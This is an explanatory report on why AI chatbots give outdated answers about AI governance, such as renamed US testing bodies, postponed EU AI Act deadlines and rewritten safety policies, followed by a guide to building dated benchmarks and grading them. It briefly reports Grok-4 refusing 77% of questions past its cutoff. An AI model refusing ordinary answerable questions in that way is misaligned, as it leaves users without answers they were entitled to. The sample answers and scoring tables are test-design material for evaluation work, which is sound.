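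A correct page on the web doesn't always fix chatbots' wrong answers. Full Fact asked chatbots about false stories again after publishing its corrections. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to answer correctly about fake images of Earth, while two other Gemini models stayed wrong. These stories were misinformation rather than outdated facts, but a new official page about an AI institute has to go through the same steps to reach the user.

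In a larger test from May 2026, the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. The test doesn't separate outdated answers from other errors. Forum AI's own AI model did the grading, so the figure deserves more caution than figures from human checkers. Forum AI also reported that the answers with the most impressive citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. If that is right, a link to an official website is weak evidence that an answer about AI policy is current.

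### Cases about AI governance, and true facts called false

There appears to be no dated, documented case of a public assistant giving an outdated account of an AI institute, an AI law or a company safety policy. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the broadcasters and Full Fact asked about news and public services, and few people outside the field would notice if an assistant used an institute's old name.

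However, assistants have dismissed real recent events as false. Two NASA astronauts spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days after their spacecraft malfunctioned. On 10 June 2025, the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. According to the EBU, Gemini called the idea "a misconception" and suggested that the user might have confused it with science fiction or misinformation. The Finnish broadcaster Yle received a very similar answer.

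The free version of Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash at the time. Pęzik and colleagues measured that model's last sharp drop in knowledge at June 2024, the month the two astronauts launched, so it may have known almost nothing about the mission. RTP's answer cited no sources, which suggests that the model didn't search. This inference combines two separate studies, but it would explain why the model treated real news as fiction.

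The latest American names could provoke the same reaction. "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" (CAISSI) sounds made up to anyone who last read about the US AI Safety Institute. A model trained in 2025 might tell a user who mentions CAISSI that no such body exists. That would mislead the user more than an old name would, because it discredits correct information the user already has.

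### Remedies that developers use

Developers can add information to a model's prompt, let it search, or change its weights. The table compares these options for a model whose training text ends in January 2026. In December 2026 a user asks it which US body tests frontier AI models. The answers in the table are predictions, not test results.

| Remedy | Likely answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
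| Today's date in the system prompt | CAISI | The date doesn't reveal that the name changed again. |
| The new name in the system prompt | CAISSI | Someone has to write the line and keep it up to date. |
| Web search | CAISSI, if the search finds a recent page | Most pages about the body use an older name. |
| An edit to the model's weights | CAISSI, at least for similar questions | Related facts may stay as they were. |
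| A new model with later training data | CAISSI or an older name | The model may know the new name and still default to the old one. |

Adding today's date to the prompt is very easy, but it helps only with changes the model has already learned. In the Vietnamese test, the date helped less in the system prompt than in the user's question.

Writing facts into the system prompt by hand, as Anthropic reportedly did with the 2025 presidential inauguration, is more direct because the model doesn't have to infer anything from a date. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works for institutes or laws, but the experiment with stated end dates suggests that large models would use facts supplied this way well.

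The method suits a few facts that many users ask about. It would be impractical for every deadline in the EU AI Act and every version of every safety policy, because the model would have to read all of them in every conversation. Hand-written facts also go out of date. A line added in July 2025 saying that the US AI Safety Institute "is now called CAISI" would have corrected answers for over a year and caused errors from October 2026. The line would be safer if it included dates and someone were responsible for checking it.

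Search covers far more facts, and nobody has to predict what users will ask. TRT Haber reports that Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, has called on AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. The evidence on outdated documents supports using authoritative sources as much as live ones, though even an official website can hold several superseded versions of a policy. Instead of searching the whole web, an assistant built for AI governance could search a small collection in which every document is labelled with its start and end dates, but it would then depend on whoever maintains the collection.

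Retraining gives a model many new facts at once, but it is slow and expensive. The Vietnamese test also showed that learning a newer fact doesn't reliably change a model's default answer.

Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to one question, without retraining the rest. It could be quick, but when a body is renamed, more than one answer has to change. An edit that replaces "CAISI" with "CAISSI" might not change how the model describes the body's director, publications and consortium, much as van Adrichem and colleagues' edits to the year a model states barely affected its verb tenses. For institutes and policies that change several times a year, a document marked with its date is also easier to correct than an edited model, and a user can check it.

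## How to test a model on these facts

No existing benchmark (a standard set of questions for comparing models) appears to combine questions about AI governance, reference answers with dates attached, and a separate count of the model's outdated answers. Testers who want to know how a model handles renamed institutes, postponed deadlines and rewritten policies will have to build their own.

### What existing benchmarks cover

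Some benchmarks test what models know about themselves. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine and colleagues, 2024) tests what models know about their training data and deployment, and whether they recognise text they wrote. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses several of that dataset's tasks among its 14,381 items on 15 abilities, such as judging one's own confidence or noticing an evaluation. None of the 15 concerns institutions, laws or company policies. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) uses "self-awareness" to mean a model's judgement of when it needs a tool. That judgement matters for search, but the benchmark doesn't cover institutional facts either.

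Other benchmarks deal with the EU AI Act. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) had models rate how well 120 invented AI systems complied with one of the Act's articles. On a five-point scale, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating in all but seven cases. But the prompt included the text of the article, so the test doesn't show whether a model knows the current law.

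The closest match is *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), which tested five specialised assistants and three general systems on 110 open questions about the Act. Its answer key describes the law as of 1 May 2026 and leaves out the Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, before testing ended in about mid-August. One of the general systems answered from excerpts of the Act's official text and got about 89% of the questions fully right. A system that reads only the original text can therefore score well and still give a company the superseded August 2026 deadline. The benchmark also counts outdated answers as ordinary errors instead of labelling them separately.

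General benchmarks on changing facts are better designed for this purpose. Phan and Nguyen compared ten of them and found two that include unchanged facts and also score outdated answers separately. One is a set of questions about cloud services and diseases by Nakshatri and colleagues. The other is EvolvingQA, which uses edits to Wikipedia. A third benchmark, ChroKnowBench, takes some of its changing facts from US federal regulations, but it doesn't score outdated answers separately.

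### Building the answer key

An answer key with dates needs one row for each period in which an answer holds. Each row gives the question, the answer, its start and end dates, the official page that supports it, and the date someone last checked that page. If the record gives only a range of dates for a change, as it does for the renaming of CAISI, the test should not include questions about days within that range.

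Official pages can contain errors, so the tester should compare each row with an independent source. Phan and Nguyen did this for the Vietnamese reform. The official table and a separately built one agreed on 10,564 of 10,565 pairs of old and new wards. The researchers used the legal texts to settle the remaining differences and found three wrong codes and one missing pair in the official table.

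The answer key must also list the answers that used to be correct, so that a scorer can tell an outdated answer from an invented one. The entry for the US testing body needs two old names, to show whether a model is one renaming behind or two.

Facts that haven't changed serve as controls. The best controls come from the same event as the changed facts, because training data that covers the event will probably include both.

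| Event | Changed fact | Control |
|---|---|---|
| EU Omnibus, July 2026 | Start of the duties for AI hiring systems | Start of the duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| Anthropic's policy rewrite, February 2026 | Whether Anthropic promises in general to pause | Who approves changes to the policy |
| US "Super Intelligence" order, September 2026 | Name of the testing body | Agency that houses the body |

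The answer to a policy question usually needs several points. Virgolin and colleagues wrote up to five criteria for each question and had a grader mark each one as passed or failed. In a test of outdated knowledge, each criterion also needs its own dates and old version. Some criteria should list claims the answer must not make, such as "Anthropic must pause whenever its safeguards are inadequate". Otherwise, an answer could satisfy every criterion and still include an outdated claim.

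Criteria can also be too strict. In Virgolin and colleagues' test, two of the questions that systems failed most often required a clear "no", but most answers said "not necessarily". The researchers concede that these failures may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

### Asking the questions

The tester asks about each fact in three forms, which Phan and Nguyen used for Vietnamese wards:

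- Plain: "When do the EU AI Act's duties for AI hiring systems begin to apply?"
- Dated: "As of December 2026, when do the EU AI Act's duties for AI hiring systems begin to apply?"
- Change named: "After the 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act, when do its duties for AI hiring systems begin to apply?"

The tester should ask each question in a new conversation, so that earlier questions don't give hints. All three forms should include the same permission to answer "I don't know". The tester should repeat each question several times. When Phan and Nguyen ran some of their questions three times, one model gave the same kind of answer in all three runs for only 56% of them.

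Before scoring, the tester has to define what counts as knowing the newer fact. Phan and Nguyen could judge each model's knowledge once, because all their questions concerned one reform. Changes in AI governance are mostly unrelated, so the tester has to judge each fact separately. A reasonable rule is that the model knows the newer fact if it gives the newer answer in most repeats of either the dated form of the question or the form that names the change.

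The tester also needs to know the model's effective cutoff for AI governance. They could find it with a smaller version of the news test by Pęzik and colleagues, using questions about AI governance events. These questions should not cover facts from the main test, because it would be circular to use the same answers to set the cutoff and to explain the errors. If accuracy falls twice, as it did for several models in their study, the tester should separately report results for facts dated between the two drops.

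Testers should count refusals separately, because they can look like missing knowledge. Grok-4 refused 6.5% of questions before its accuracy began to fall and 77% afterwards.

The tester should then run the whole test twice, first without search to measure what the model learned in training, and then with search to measure what a user of the assistant would get. During the run with search, the tester should save every query and every page the assistant retrieved. *From Knowing to Acting* found that a high success rate can hide poor decisions about when to use tools. The tester can use the saved record to see whether a wrong answer arose because the assistant didn't search, found only old pages, or found the current page but didn't use it.

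### Scoring the answers

Five labels are enough for most answers:

- **Current:** the answer settles on the fact that holds on the date in question.
- **Outdated:** it settles on a superseded fact.
- **Both:** it gives the current fact and a superseded one without making clear which holds.
- **Wrong:** it gives something that was never true of the subject, which includes fabricated answers.
- **Abstained:** it makes no claim about the date in question.

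The table applies these labels to answers that a model might give in December 2026 when asked which US body tests frontier AI models.

| Answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "CAISSI, formerly CAISI" | Current | The old name appears only as history. |
| "CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute" | Outdated | The answer includes the first renaming but presents CAISI as the current name. |
| "CAISI, which became CAISSI in autumn 2026" | Current | The answer settles on the new name. |
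| "CAISI or CAISSI" | Both | A reader can't tell which name holds. |
| "In January 2026 it was CAISI. I don't know if that has changed." | Abstained | The statement about January is true, and the answer claims nothing about December. |
| "The Center for AI Security and Innovation" | Wrong | The name comes from a bill that Congress has not passed. |

These labels depend on the whole answer, not on which name comes first. Phan and Nguyen's scoring program used the order of the names, and its labels matched those of two human markers on 93% and 92% of 200 answers. But the human markers thought about a third of the sampled answers that began with the old province settled on the new one.

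For the British institute, the question should ask for the full name, since "AISI" fits both the old name and the current one.

### A worked example

All figures in this example are invented. A tester asks one model, with search turned off, about 40 facts that have changed. The model's effective cutoff for AI governance is January 2026. Of the facts, 24 changed before the cutoff and 16 after it.

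| Answer to the plain question | Changed before the cutoff | Changed after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 9 | 0 |
| Outdated | 12 | 13 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 |
| Abstained | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 16 |

The model *could not know* 16 of the 40 newer facts, or 40%. This share depends as much on which facts the tester chose as on the model, since an answer key with more recent changes would raise it.

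For the 12 outdated answers about earlier changes, the tester asks the other two forms of the question. Suppose that six answers become current when the question includes a date, two more only when it names the change, and four stay outdated. The model then *knows but does not use* eight of the 24 facts it could have learned, or 33%. *A date recovers* six of those eight, or 75%. In the other four cases, the test can't show whether the model never learned the newer fact or can't recall it.

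A rough 95% margin of error for a share *p* of *n* facts is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 8 of 24 it is 1.96 × √(0.333 × 0.667/24), or about 19 percentage points, so the true share could be from 14% to 52%. For 6 of 8 the formula gives an upper limit above 100%, while the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 41% to 93%.

Even these margins are too narrow if several facts come from one event. Suppose the 24 facts come in pairs from 12 events, and the model always gets both facts in a pair right or both wrong. The test then contains only 12 independent observations, and the margin for the 33% grows to 27 points. Phan and Nguyen allowed for this by grouping wards by their old province when they calculated their margins. Ten effects no longer seemed established, although they had when each ward was treated separately. To reduce the margin to 10 points, a tester would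 need about 85 independent changes, so the key would have to cover many countries and companies.

The controls can change how the tester interprets the result. Suppose the model answers 18 of 20 unchanged facts correctly in the plain and dated forms, but only 14 when the question names a change. Naming a change has then led it to invent changes, so the two facts it recovered only in that form may be lucky guesses. Phan and Nguyen also used unchanged places to test 41 models that had not learned of the Vietnamese reform. Naming the reform shifted the results for those places by at least 10 points in 17 of the models. They therefore treat the effect of a date as their main estimate and the effect of naming the change as an upper limit. By that standard, the hypothetical model has learned but does not use six of the 24 facts, or 25%.

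### Keys that expire

An answer key can go out of date during testing, as the EU AI Act benchmark shows. The tester can plan for some changes. For example, the correct answer to "Is New York's RAISE Act in effect?" will change on 1 January 2027. Other changes come without warning, so someone should recheck every row on the day of the test.

The tester should save each answer with its date and grade it against the key for that date. Otherwise, a later correction to the key could make a right answer wrong. Phan and Nguyen name each version of their dataset after the date it describes and don't change released versions. Vietnam reclassified some provinces and communes in 2026, after the reform their test covers. Because the dataset described a fixed date, the researchers could identify the four questions whose answers were no longer current.

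A published key also loses value over time, because later models may learn the answers from it.

### Graders with outdated knowledge

Testers often use a language model to grade answers against an answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), researchers examined what happens when the key contradicts what the grader learned in training. They replaced correct answers in the key with different ones and told 13 models to grade according to the key. On FreshQA, a set of questions that includes fast-changing facts, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97% to 64% with random replacements and from 98% to 90% with plausible ones. The graders had the most trouble with answers that matched the altered key, often marking them wrong.

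A grader trained in 2025 could reject "CAISSI" in the same way. This case is probably closer to the plausible replacements, since the new name sounds like a government body's. Lee and colleagues also found smaller losses on fast-changing facts than on stable ones, perhaps because model confidence is lower on the fast-changing ones.

Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key helped but didn't solve the problem. Step-by-step reasoning reduced its loss with plausible replacements from 8.4 points to 2.1, but slightly increased its loss with random ones.

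It is unclear whether stronger models make safer graders. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points with either kind of replacement. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that the problem may grow in the most capable models, but its evidence is GPT-5.2's results on a different task. Lee and colleagues' evidence is better because they tested graders directly, though they covered only one model of GPT-5's generation.

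A grader model that agrees with human markers on one test may still mark wrongly when the answer key contradicts what it learned. Virgolin and colleagues checked 50 of their grader's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. But their answer key described a law that had been public since 2024, so it probably contradicted little of what the grader had learned.

A text-matching program can grade names, dates and yes-or-no questions about legal status, which avoids relying on a grading model whose own knowledge may be outdated. Policy questions may still need a model or a person to grade them. Before relying on a model, the tester can have it grade the correct answers from the answer key, including the newest names. If the model marks one of these answers wrong, it isn't fit to grade that question.

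### Hints and hidden dates

A question can reveal the change it is meant to test. The wording of "Has the EU postponed its August 2026 deadline?" suggests a postponement, and a multiple-choice question that lists CAISSI supplies a name the model might not have recalled. Phan and Nguyen excluded 779 of their own questions from their comparison of changed and unchanged places because a model could copy the answer from the question.

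Follow-up questions can also be hints. In one version of the EU AI Act benchmark, each question came after a longer conversation, and the user then objected that the answer might contain hallucinations. One general system went from 71% to 77% of questions fully right, although Virgolin and colleagues had expected worse results. The objection apparently led it to improve weak answers, so a tester who asks "Are you sure?" should score the first answer separately.

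Companies that run models on their own servers may add today's date to the prompt without showing the tester, so a question written without a date may reach the model with one. Phan and Nguyen asked GPT-5.5 for the date seven times through a reseller, and it answered correctly every time although they hadn't supplied the date. They also cite Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that changing only the date in the system prompt could shift scores by up to 14 points, even on questions that have nothing to do with time. Before the main test, the tester should ask the model for today's date in several new conversations. If it answers correctly, the test results can't show how it would behave without the date.

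Other settings can also differ from what the tester requested. Phan and Nguyen asked for reasoning to be turned off in models they used through the reseller, but several still reasoned on at least 79% of the questions. They detected this by comparing the number of tokens the service reported with the length of the visible answer. Companies can also replace a hosted model without changing its name, so a test repeated a month later may run on a different model.
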